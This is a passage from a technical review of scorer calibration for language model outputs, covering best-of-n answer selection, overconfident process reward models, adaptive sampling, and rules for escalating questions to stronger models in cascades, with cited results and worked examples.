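The two winners are almost equally good, but the halved scores make A's look four times as good as B's. Multiplying both scores by the same number wouldn't help, because the ratio would still be four to one. A threshold of 0.8 on the halved scores would reject B's winner even though its expected quality is above 0.8.

The formula assumes that answers to every question have the same average quality. In practice some questions are easier and get better answers, so a high average score partly reflects real quality and should get more weight than a tenth. The right weight depends on the scorer and the mix of questions, and a developer can only find it by using labelled answers to many different questions.

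Hu and Tang tested part of this correction on models that rewrite their own instructions. Each of four candidate rewrites was scored by its gain in accuracy over the current instructions on a small set of test items, so any error in the measured accuracy of the current instructions affected all four scores equally. With 16 test items, the winners' average measured advantage differed from their average advantage on held-out items by 5.0 points. Shrinking each winner's lead over the other rewrites reduced the difference to at most 0.6 points. These figures are averages, and the shrinkage factor from any single run was imprecise.

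### Checking the answers that the system returns

Researchers often measure calibration over all candidates, but users see only the highest-scoring answer to each question. Calibration can differ greatly between the two sets. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions eight times, and is always right on 50 of them and always wrong on the other 50. A scorer gives 0.8 to all 400 correct answers. For each question the model can't solve, the scorer gives 0.8 to two of the eight wrong answers and 0 to the other six. Over all candidates, the scorer is perfectly calibrated, because 400 of the 500 answers scored 0.8 are correct and none of the 300 scored 0 are. But the selected answer to every question has a score of 0.8, and only half of these answers are correct.

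The scorer is perfectly calibrated over the 800 candidates, because 400 of the 500 answers that score 0.8 are correct and all the answers that score 0 are wrong. However, the winner scores 0.8 on all 100 questions and is correct on only 50. If a system accepted answers that score 0.8, 20% of its accepted answers would be wrong with one candidate per question, and 50% with eight.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, measured the same effect on GSM8K. Balaji used single answers to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%, then applied it to the best of up to 32 answers. For one of the four main combinations of model and scorer, the error rate among accepted answers rose from about 8.7% with one candidate to about 15.2% with 32. Two others also went from below the target to above it. The fourth stayed at about 7%, and it was the only one for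 which drawing more candidates steadily improved accuracy.

These figures come from few cases, because the procedure found no acceptable threshold in 86% to 97% of the random splits of the data. When Balaji instead set the threshold on answers the scorer had already selected, the threshold was valid again. But with 32 candidates, three of the four combinations accepted at most 0.5% of answers. Checking calibration on the selected answers reveals the problem but doesn't make a weak scorer useful.

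A scorer that takes in all the candidates together can do better than one that scores each answer alone. In the example with 100 questions, six scores of 0 among the eight answers would identify every question that the model can't solve. Kim and colleagues built such a scorer, a small network that uses the hidden states of all the answers and the share of candidates that agree on each one. With 64 answers per problem on the AIME competition problems, its Brier score was 0.039, compared with 0.086 for a network that scores each answer alone. It was also better calibrated on the answers it selected than the scorers that rate answers separately were on theirs.

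The joint scorer also improved selection. On AMC12, another competition set, it chose a correct answer 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best other method. Its advantage became consistent only with 16 or more candidates, and it needs access to the answering model's hidden states.

### Process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues measured how far process reward models overestimate the chance of finishing a solution correctly. They had six models solve problems from MATH500 and the harder 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They then completed each partial solution eight times and compared the share of correct completions with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives the ECE before and after a correction they developed.

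| Answering model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the error came from scores that were too high. On AIME, overestimates made up at least 96% of the squared error for every model. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weak models and hard problems. The MATH500 figures fit this, since the two Llama models at the top of the table solve the fewest problems there. But on AIME, the two R1 reasoning models had the highest ECE, even though one of them, R1-Qwen-7B, solves the most problems. Perhaps its wrong steps are more convincing,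 since verifiers also catch a smaller share of strong models' errors.

The lowest figure in the table, 0.004, is easy to achieve because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems. A scorer that always gave its answers a score of zero would do about as well.

#### Two sources of error

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

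score − true chance = (score − labelling model's chance) + (labelling model's chance − answering model's chance).

The labelling model is the one whose completions supplied the training labels. If it would finish a partial solution correctly 90% of the time, the answering model would do so 30% of the time, and the score is 0.85, then the score is 0.55 too high for the answering model. This error is the sum of −0.05, from the scorer's error in predicting the labelling model's success rate, and 0.60, from the difference between the two models. Even a scorer that had learned its labels perfectly would be off by 0.60.

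Their experiments on mathematics problems with images tested separately the effects of the type of problem and the model finishing the solutions. When the model that produced the training labels also finished the solutions, the predictor's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger for an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the predictor's scores were too high on average, even for familiar problems.

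Qiao and colleagues address this by training several scorers and taking a weighted average of their scores. The weights favour low scores and scorers that are reliable on similar steps. For three equally reliable scorers with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, one setting of the method gives 0.59 instead of the plain average of 0.70. But a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score, so this correction fails when every score is far too high.

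#### Why temperature scaling falls short

Temperature scaling pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. No temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so the method can't correct a score of 0.9 for a step whose true chance is 0.3.

Park and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. Both can lower a score by any amount, but like temperature scaling, they always convert the same score to the same probability. If a score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of success on a MATH problem and a 20% chance on an AIME problem, no single conversion can be right for both. All three methods helped when nearly all the scores were too high, as they were for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, but they typically failed on AIME.

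#### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues' own correction retrains a small part of the scorer, so the adjustment can depend on the content of the question and the steps so far. The new scorer outputs three numbers for each partial solution, its estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, since the true rate should be lower in only one case in ten. For quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

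β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02. Because an overestimate has nine times the loss of an equally large underestimate, the average loss is lowest when underestimates are nine times as common as overestimates. The errors in the table use the 50% quantile, for which overestimates and underestimates of the same size have the same loss.

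The drawback is the amount of data required. The researchers used 500 training problems, eight solutions to each problem, and eight completions from each step of a solution. At 20 steps per solution, that comes to 640,000 completions for each answering model.

### Choosing how many answers to draw

If each answer has an independent chance p of being correct, all n answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For coverage of at least C, the system therefore needs

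n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. With C = 0.95 and p = 0.3, the formula gives 8.4, so nine draws are enough. If the scorer wrongly puts p at 0.6, the system draws only four answers, and coverage is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. An error in the other direction costs computation instead. A score of 0.15 leads to 19 draws, about twice as many as necessary, and coverage of 99.9%.

Even a calibrated score can lead to too few draws. Suppose a score of 0.3 covers two equally common kinds of question, one where each answer has a 10% chance of being correct and one where it has a 50% chance. The score is right on average, but nine draws produce a correct answer for only 61% of the harder questions and 80% overall. For this reason, Park and colleagues put the cautious 10% quantile into the formula instead of the average.

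They tested the rule with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 draws. The scorer set n from the question alone, before the model wrote any answer. In every case, they then used the original, uncorrected scores to select the answer. The table gives the results on MATH500.

| Answering model | One answer | 64 answers | n from uncalibrated scores | n from calibrated scores | Average draws, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
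| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 22 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The uncalibrated scores were so high that the rule drew only about one answer per question, which removed almost all the benefit of selection. With calibrated scores, the system drew 36% to 77% fewer answers than with a fixed 64 per question and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. It drew about four times as many answers for the hardest problems as for the easiest, so the correction did more than lower every score by the same amount. The comparison with 64 overstates the benefit of adapting the number of answers to the question, because a smaller fixed number would also reduce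 the number drawn.

On AIME, the rule saved at most 10% of the draws because nearly every problem was hard enough to need the maximum. Accuracy was higher than with 64 draws for some models and lower for others, but with only 60 problems, these differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

Later methods also use the uncertainty in the predicted success rate. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) replaces the fixed quantiles with a full distribution and draws more answers when success is uncertain. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains the scorer to estimate how reliable each of its predictions is. Using that estimate to allocate computation reduced token use by up to 34% and improved accuracy.

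A system can also start all the answers at once and stop as soon as one answer's score passes a threshold. A second version of Kim and colleagues' joint scorer works this way, rating the intermediate answers from 64 parallel solutions as they appear. On MATH, it matched the best accuracy of scorers that judge answers separately, with less than half the tokens.

For very hard questions, a good estimate of p is mainly useful as a reason to stop drawing answers. At p = 0.01, reaching 95% coverage takes 299 answers, and the selector would still have to find the few correct ones. Park and colleagues gave such questions the maximum number of draws, but they point out that a system could instead pass them to a more capable model.

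## The rule for escalating to a stronger model

A stronger model costs more and does not always give a better answer, so a system should escalate a question only when the expected gain in accuracy is worth the extra cost.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Let p be the probability that the current answer is correct, P the probability that the strong model would answer the same question correctly, and c the cost of asking it, on the same scale as accuracy. If a correct answer is worth $1 to the operator and a call to the strong model costs 10 cents, c is 0.10. Keeping the current answer is worth p on average, and escalating is worth P − c, so the system should escalate when

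P − p > c.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that no other rule balances errors and cost better.

Suppose the strong model has an 85% chance of being right on every question and c is 0.10. Escalating is then worth 0.75, so the system should keep any answer with at least a 75% chance of being correct. If the scorer gives 0.80 to an answer that is correct only 65% of the time, the system keeps an answer worth 0.65, which is 0.10 less than escalating would be worth.

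Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision always loses the difference between the gain from escalating and its cost. Wrongly keeping an answer with a 74% chance of being correct therefore loses only 0.01. A scoring error loses nothing if it leaves the score on the same side of the threshold. For example, the system should keep an answer with an 80% chance of being correct, and it still does so if the answer is scored 0.99.

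When the system escalates to a person who is always right, P is 1 and the threshold is 1 − c. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives this threshold as one minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%.

Many developers cannot put a price on an error, so they set a budget or an accuracy target. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) maximizes quality for a given average cost, while the cascade in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) minimizes cost within a given accuracy tolerance. Both approaches still imply a price for an error. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of escalated questions leads to the same rule, and the cap determines c.

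The rule ignores the cost of the current answer because the system has already paid it. That cost does matter when deciding whether to use a cascade at all. The comparison works as it does for a strong checker that could have answered alone. If the weak model writes k candidates for every question, the system escalates a share r of the questions, and a strong answer costs γ times as much as one candidate, then, as Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out, the cascade is cheaper than always calling the strong model only if

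γ > k / (1 − r).

If the system generates eight candidates per question and escalates 30% of questions, it is cheaper than always using the strong model only when a strong answer costs more than 11.4 times as much as a candidate. The scorer's cost raises that threshold.

### When a tuned threshold is enough

Adjusting the threshold corrects for any distortion that keeps the scores in the same order and is the same for all questions. For example, if the scorer overstates every probability by 0.15, a threshold of 0.90 leads to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.75 would with exact probabilities.

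The developer can choose a threshold without knowing what the distortion is, by running both models on labelled questions and comparing the accuracy and cost at each possible threshold. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) applies this method to the scoring of students' work. A small and a large model each made the same 2,100 scoring decisions. The researchers tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and looked for the cheapest one that kept a standard measure of agreement within 0.02 of the large model's. They note that this procedure depends only on the ranking of the confidence values. It cannot make up for a poor ranking. One small model gave such similar confidence values to all its decisions that no threshold met the target.

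For a single kind of question, this limits what calibration can add. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) used isotonic regression to turn a model's token probabilities into error probabilities for photo-search queries. At the same reported accuracy, the resulting cascade cost 5% less than one that used a different method to set a threshold on the raw signal. Kotte attributes the saving to calibration, but isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores except for ties, so a threshold on the raw signal could have selected almost the same questions. The saving more likely comes from how each method chose its threshold, or from small differences in accuracy that rounding hides.

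#### Distortions that vary between questions

Suppose that a scorer gives 0.80 to every answer, that half the questions are about mathematics and half about history, and that the answers are correct 65% of the time in mathematics and 95% in history. The scorer is perfectly calibrated overall, because 80% of the answers are correct. With the strong model and cost from before, the possible policies have these values per question:

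| Policy | Mathematics | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Escalate every question | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Escalate only mathematics | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

No threshold on this score can produce the best policy, because the score is the same for both subjects.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar pattern in GPT-5-mini. They estimated the model's confidence in its decisions from how often it chose to pass them to a human. The implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of Wikipedia comments.

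The length of an answer can also distort its score. Gupta and colleagues examined the probability a model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, as multiplied step scores do, so a fixed threshold tends to escalate long answers regardless of quality. Averaging the log-probabilities instead tended to escalate short answers too often. Averaging can also hide one very uncertain token, such as a name, among many predictable ones.

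A developer who knows the types of question in advance can set a threshold for each. *RouteNLP* (2026) uses 500 labelled examples for each combination of task and model, so ten tasks with two thresholds each would need 10,000 labels. Calibrating the scores separately for each type also takes labels, but it lets the same threshold work for every type.

#### Changes after deployment

The developer can recalculate the threshold directly from calibrated probabilities when prices change. If the cost of the strong model falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the new threshold is 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. With uncalibrated scores, the developer has to repeat the search for a threshold on labelled questions.

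Neither approach works if the relationship between scores and correctness changes, for example because users start asking different questions. The developer then needs new labels to choose a new threshold, and it matters whether the model was trained on them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a system that retrained its model as conditions changed and then chose a new threshold using examples from the training data. This threshold often failed when new scenarios appeared. Choosing it on labels that the model had not trained on reduced the share of periods with accuracy below the promised level by 9.2 percentage points.

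### Why the current answer's score is not enough

The threshold of 0.75 depends on the assumption that the strong model is equally accurate on every question. Kotte's proof that a threshold is optimal relies on the same assumption, which held well for the photo searches. The large model's accuracy was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries.

On other tasks, questions that are hard for the weak model are often hard for the strong one too. Compare two questions, again with a cost of 0.10:

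| Question | Weak model correct | Strong model correct | Gain | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5 points | No |
| B | 60% | 90% | 30 points | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.75 on the weak model's probability, the system would escalate both questions. If the budget allowed only one escalation, it would choose question A, where the strong model is unlikely to help.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the weak model's probability of being correct is enough to decide when to escalate if it ranks questions in the same order as the gain from escalating. They find that this can fail when the strong model is a specialist, some labels are wrong, or the questions differ from those in training. In one experiment, the weak model classified photos of all kinds, while the strong one had trained on every dog photo in the dataset but only 2% or 4% of the others. A rule based on the weak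 model's confidence wasted escalations on photos of other things. Comparing both models' confidence gave better results, but it required running the strong model on every photo, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

Pishehvar and colleagues tested an escalation signal on 250 GSM8K problems, using Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The signal was the amount of disagreement among ten answers from the small model. Its AUROC was 0.871 for predicting that the small model was wrong, but only 0.734 for predicting that the small model was wrong and the large one right. Escalation tends to help most on questions of medium difficulty, because both models usually solve the easy ones and fail on the hardest. In this study, both models failed on 43% of the problems.

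### Predicting the gain

The alternative is to predict the difference between the models directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on labelled questions and give each question the label

z = (1 if the strong model is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the weak model is right, otherwise 0).

The label z is 1 if escalation corrects an error, −1 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. A small network learns to predict z from the weak model's output. Its training loss is the squared error, which is lowest when the prediction equals the expected value of z, P − p. The system escalates when the prediction exceeds c.

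Hao and colleagues use a simpler method with no network to train. They sort labelled questions into groups by the weak model's confidence and calculate the strong model's average advantage in each group, using calibrated confidence for both models. The following figures are invented:

| Weak model's confidence | Strong model's confidence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
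| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

With a cost of 0.10, the system should escalate only the middle group. An ordinary threshold can't do this, because any threshold that escalates the middle group also escalates the lowest one. But the method uses only the weak model's confidence, so it treats a dog photo and a photo of something else the same when the confidence is the same.

#### How well gain prediction works

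Bouchard compared scores trained to predict the gain with scores trained to predict the weak model's correctness, using two-model cascades on five benchmarks. When the scores used a numerical summary of the question and answer, predicting the gain raised the cascade's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made almost no difference on the fifth. When the scores used only token probabilities, predicting the gain added at most 0.6 points. The better gain predictor beat all five untrained confidence measures on three benchmarks, but it lost to all of them on one and to three of them on another. Developers should therefore compare it with a simple confidence measure before using it.

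Training is difficult partly because escalation changes the outcome for only a minority of questions, so most labels are zero. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even a network with two small hidden layers could fit the training questions closely and still do badly on new ones.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering*, where escalation meant giving the same model five pages of a document instead of one. The extra pages corrected the answers to 26 of 150 questions, made 14 correct answers wrong and made no difference to the other 110. The predicted gain had an AUROC of only 0.60 for identifying the questions that improved. The number of tokens each escalation used was much easier to predict, with estimates that explained 93% of its variation.

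When escalation costs vary between questions, a system with a fixed budget should rank the questions by expected gain per unit of cost. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a budget of 10% of what escalating every question would require. Ranking by predicted gain per token allowed 18 escalations, six of which corrected an answer. Ranking by predicted gain alone allowed 11 longer calls, one of which corrected an answer. Each set also made two correct answers wrong. With a budget of 50%, both rankings did worse than a simple rule based on how clearly the best page stood out in the search. At that budget, errors in the predicted gain outweighed the benefit of estimating cost well.

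### When a perfect error detector does worse than chance

Suppose that a weak and a strong model answer the same 100 questions.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 50 |
| Only the weak model right | 5 |
| Only the strong model right | 25 |
| Neither right | 20 |

Of 100 questions, the weak model gets 55 right and the strong model gets 75 right. A score ranks the 20 questions that neither model can answer lowest, then the 25 that only the strong model gets right, and then the 55 that the weak model gets right. The score's AUROC is 1 because it ranks every question the weak model gets wrong below every question it gets right.

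If the budget allows 20 escalations, the system escalates the 20 hopeless questions and gains nothing. Escalating 20 questions at random would gain 4 correct answers on average, because the strong model gets 20 more questions right per 100 than the weak model. Another score might separate the weak model's errors from its correct answers just as perfectly, but rank the 25 fixable questions below the 20 hopeless ones. With that score, all 20 escalations would correct an error.

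| Questions escalated | Gain, random choice | Gain, hopeless questions first | Gain, fixable questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 45 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With 45 escalations, the cascade gets 80 questions right with either score, five more than the strong model alone, because it keeps the weak model's answers to the five questions that only the weak model gets right. According to a formula in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), the accuracy of a cascade equals

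weak model's accuracy + share escalated × strong model's advantage on the escalated questions.

Here that is 0.55 + 0.45 × 25/45 = 0.80. For the 20 hopeless questions, the advantage is zero.

Better calibration of the weak model's score would not solve the problem. Even if the score predicted perfectly whether the weak model's answer is correct, it would be 0 for all 45 wrong answers, so it could not distinguish the 25 questions the stronger model would answer correctly from the 20 it would also get wrong.

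### The two-AUROC identity

Bouchard derives a formula for how much a score improves on random escalation. Let a be the weak model's accuracy and b the strong model's. Let A₁ be the score's AUROC for the weak model's correctness, and A₂ the same score's AUROC for the strong model's correctness. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%,

gain over random escalation = a(1 − a)(A₁ − ½) − b(1 − b)(A₂ − ½).

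To see why, give each question a rank ρ from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. When the system escalates the lowest-ranked share t, it escalates the question if ρ is below t. Random escalation would choose the question with probability t. Averaged over all values of t, the question's chance of escalation is 1 − ρ with the score and ½ at random, a difference of ½ − ρ. Multiplying this difference by the change in correctness and averaging over questions gives

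Cov(weak model correct, ρ) − Cov(strong model correct, ρ).

Each covariance equals the model's accuracy, times one minus that accuracy, times the amount by which the AUROC exceeds ½, which gives the formula.

A score that also predicts the strong model's correctness therefore gains less. In the example, A₁ is 1 for both scores, so the weak model's term is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.124. If the five questions that only the weak model gets right fall at random among the 55 highest, the two scores compare as follows:

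| Lowest-ranked questions | A₂ | Strong model's term | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 0.87 | 0.069 | 5.5 points |
| Fixable | 0.60 | 0.019 | 10.5 points |

The score that ranks the hopeless questions lowest does worse than random escalation at 20 escalations but still beats it on average. Bouchard warns that AUROC therefore cannot determine how well a particular threshold will work.

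The identity also fits the GSM8K experiment by Pishehvar and colleagues. The small model's accuracy was 0.372 and the large model's was 0.484. The signal's AUROC was 0.871 for the small model's correctness and 0.639 for the large model's. With these values, the identity gives an average gain of 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, or 5.2 points. The measured gains, interpolated over all escalation rates, average about 5.3 points. Because the signal also predicted the large model's correctness, the gain was about 40% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

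Bouchard tested the effect of shared difficulty with simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model's correctness but varied in how much they depended on the number of other models that failed on the question. With no added dependence on difficulty, the average gain over random escalation was 3.2 to 5.7 points on the five benchmarks. With the strongest dependence, it fell to between −1.8 and 2.0 points. Reporting only how well a score detects the current model's errors can therefore hide that it is nearly useless for deciding when to escalate.

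Comparing a cascade with random escalation shows how much of its accuracy gain comes from choosing which questions to escalate. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 49.5% of questions correctly, and a larger one answered 67.5%. Escalating the 20% of questions on which the small model was most uncertain raised accuracy to 53.9%. Escalating a random 20% would have raised it to 49.5 + 0.2 × (67.5 − 49.5) = 53.1%, so the uncertainty signal accounts for only 0.8 points of the 4.4-point gain.

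### Cascades with several thresholds

With three or more models, a rule that considers only the next model can stop too early. Suppose the current answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the second model has a 55% chance at a cost of 0.10, and the third has a 95% chance at a further cost of 0.20. Stopping now is worth 0.50 and stopping after the second model is worth 0.45, so the rule would stop now, even though continuing to the third model is worth 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

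Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, compare stopping now with stopping after each later model. At each step, they calculate every option's expected quality minus λ times its expected cost, where λ is how much quality is worth giving up to save one unit of cost. They run the next model if one of the later stopping points has the highest value. They show that this rule reduces to a threshold on the current answer's score when the later models' estimated quality and cost are the same for every question.

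If a cascade does use thresholds, each one affects which questions reach the later models, so the developer has to set them together. Bouchard proves that, at the best setting, the borderline questions at every threshold have the same ratio

expected gain in accuracy / expected cost of continuing.

The cost of continuing includes the cost of any later models the question may reach. This applies when the best setting is not an extreme, such as always or never escalating at some step.

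For example, suppose escalating a borderline question from the first model raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.12 and costs 2 cents, a gain of 0.06 for each cent. Escalating one from the second model raises the chance by 0.15 and costs 5 cents, a gain of 0.03 for each cent. If the developer raises the first threshold to escalate 50 more questions, this costs $1 and adds six correct answers. Lowering the second threshold to escalate 20 fewer saves $1 and loses three. Together, the changes add three correct answers at no extra cost, and the developer can continue to shift spending until the two ratios are equal.

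Thresholds can differ even when the ratios are equal, because the models differ in accuracy, price and how they score their answers. This is one reason thresholds as different as 0.96 and 0.37 can make sense in the cascade for financial headlines.

Equal ratios also don't guarantee the best setting. For two models, Bouchard shows that they do if escalation always helps on average and the gain per unit of cost never rises with the score. The ranking that puts the hopeless questions first violates this requirement, because the gain is zero for the 20 lowest-scoring questions and one for the next 25. A developer who started with a low threshold and raised it only while each step was worth its cost would stop before reaching the fixable questions.

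In all of Bouchard's comparisons, a search guided by the ratios achieved an average test accuracy within 0.12 percentage points of an exhaustive search. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) instead uses calibration to help set the thresholds. It fits a statistical model to the calibrated confidence values of all the language models in the cascade, including how those values depend on one another, and uses it to adjust all the thresholds together. With about 300 labelled examples, this method improved the trade-off between errors and cost by up to 7.2% over standard search methods, with larger advantages for longer cascades.

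## What escalation has gained in experiments and products

The gain from escalation depends on the models, prices and scores available. Bouchard measured it with eight language models, from the small Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. The models answered competition mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions (MMLU), short factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench).

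### Two models compared with one

Four of the nine scores for deciding when to escalate were the trained predictors described earlier, two of correctness and two of gain. The other five were untrained measures based on token probabilities.

Bouchard randomly split the questions in half 50 times. For each split, a search on one half found the most accurate combination of models and thresholds at each of 500 budgets, and the other half served as the test. The table gives the average gains in percentage points at equal budgets, with the lowest and highest results among the nine scores.

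| Benchmark | Two models instead of the best single one | Allowing a third model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.3 to +3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA | +5.3 to +7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH | +2.1 to +3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
| SimpleQA | +6.2 to +8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | +4.7 to +7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

Two models did better than one on all five benchmarks, whichever score was used. The choice of score mattered less than one might expect, since the average concentration of the token probabilities, which needs no training and almost no computation, came within 1.5 points of the best-performing score on every benchmark.

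Part of this gain would exist even if the score were useless. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right, a strong one costs 10 cents and gets 80% right, and the budget is 5.5 cents per question. Only the cheap model fits the budget, so the single-model baseline is 60%. But sending a random half of the questions to each model also costs 5.5 cents on average, and gets 70% right. With eight models at different prices, the gaps between them are smaller, but the measured gain still includes the benefit of mixing models as well as the benefit of escalating the right questions.

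### Why a third model added so little

Allowing three, four or five models did not raise average test accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. With the five untrained scores, adding a third model changed accuracy by −0.13 to +0.27 points. The largest losses occurred with a trained score that predicts the next model's advantage from a numerical summary of the question and answer.

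Accuracy can fall because a search over longer cascades has more ways to fit chance patterns in the tuning questions. But a third model added little even when Bouchard tuned and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting could not reduce the gain. It added at most 0.9 points at any budget, and on four of the five benchmarks it added at most 0.5 points at more than 99% of budgets.

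To find out what would make a longer cascade worthwhile, Bouchard replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones, using an answer key to set how well they predicted the current model's correctness, measured by AUROC. Allowing a third model lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks when the AUROC was 0.5 or 0.6, but raised it on four of them when the AUROC was 0.9. The real confidence scores in the selected two-model cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

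A high AUROC was not enough, however. The next table gives results for the simulated scores described earlier, which keep an AUROC of 0.9 but depend increasingly on shared difficulty. The first three columns of figures show the gain from allowing a third model, in percentage points, and the last shows how well the first model's score predicts whether the answer after escalation is correct.

| Benchmark | No added difficulty | Half difficulty | Highest possible share | AUROC for the later answer, lowest to highest share |
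|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.81 | +0.20 | −0.15 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| TriviaQA | +1.07 | +0.03 | −0.04 | 0.71 to 0.91 |
| MATH | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| SimpleQA | +0.57 | −0.21 | −0.08 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.64 to 0.89 |

When difficulty made up half of the signal, most of the benefit of a third model was already gone, as the two-AUROC identity suggests. Two-model cascades still beat single models when the share of difficulty was highest, even though on three benchmarks escalating by the first score was then slightly worse on average than escalating at random. This fits the earlier example, in which mixing models helps even without information about the questions.

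With real scores, prices made little difference to what a third model contributed. Bouchard fixed the prices of the cheapest and most expensive models and varied the other six models' prices between them in nine patterns. In every pattern, adding a third model lowered accuracy slightly on four benchmarks and raised it on TriviaQA. With the best simulated scores, the pattern of prices changed the third model's contribution by 0.67 to 1.40 points on four benchmarks, so prices could matter more if scores improve.

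The experiment left out three common signals: agreement among repeated samples, a judge's grade, and the model's own confidence when asked in a separate call. All three require extra generation, which adds to the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce. The result therefore applies to scores that need almost no extra computation. A verifier that finds a specific mistake in an answer might provide the kind of signal that made a third model useful in the simulation, but one that only recognises a hard topic would not. Bouchard also averaged over budgets and used a single set of models, so a longer cascade could still be best at a particular budget.

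### Three confidence signals in a grading system

A model can also state its confidence in the same response as its answer, which takes almost no extra computation. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tested this on conversations between a chatbot and high-school students about mathematics problems at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. A model judged whether a student had shown a particular kind of understanding, then gave the probability that its judgment was right. Three human experts made the same judgments, and their majority view counted as correct.

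Agreement in the table is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The savings are relative to using the large model for everything.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.097 |
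| Different confidence values used | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Agreement, small model | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Agreement, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Agreement, large model | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cost saved | 76% | 49% | 81% |

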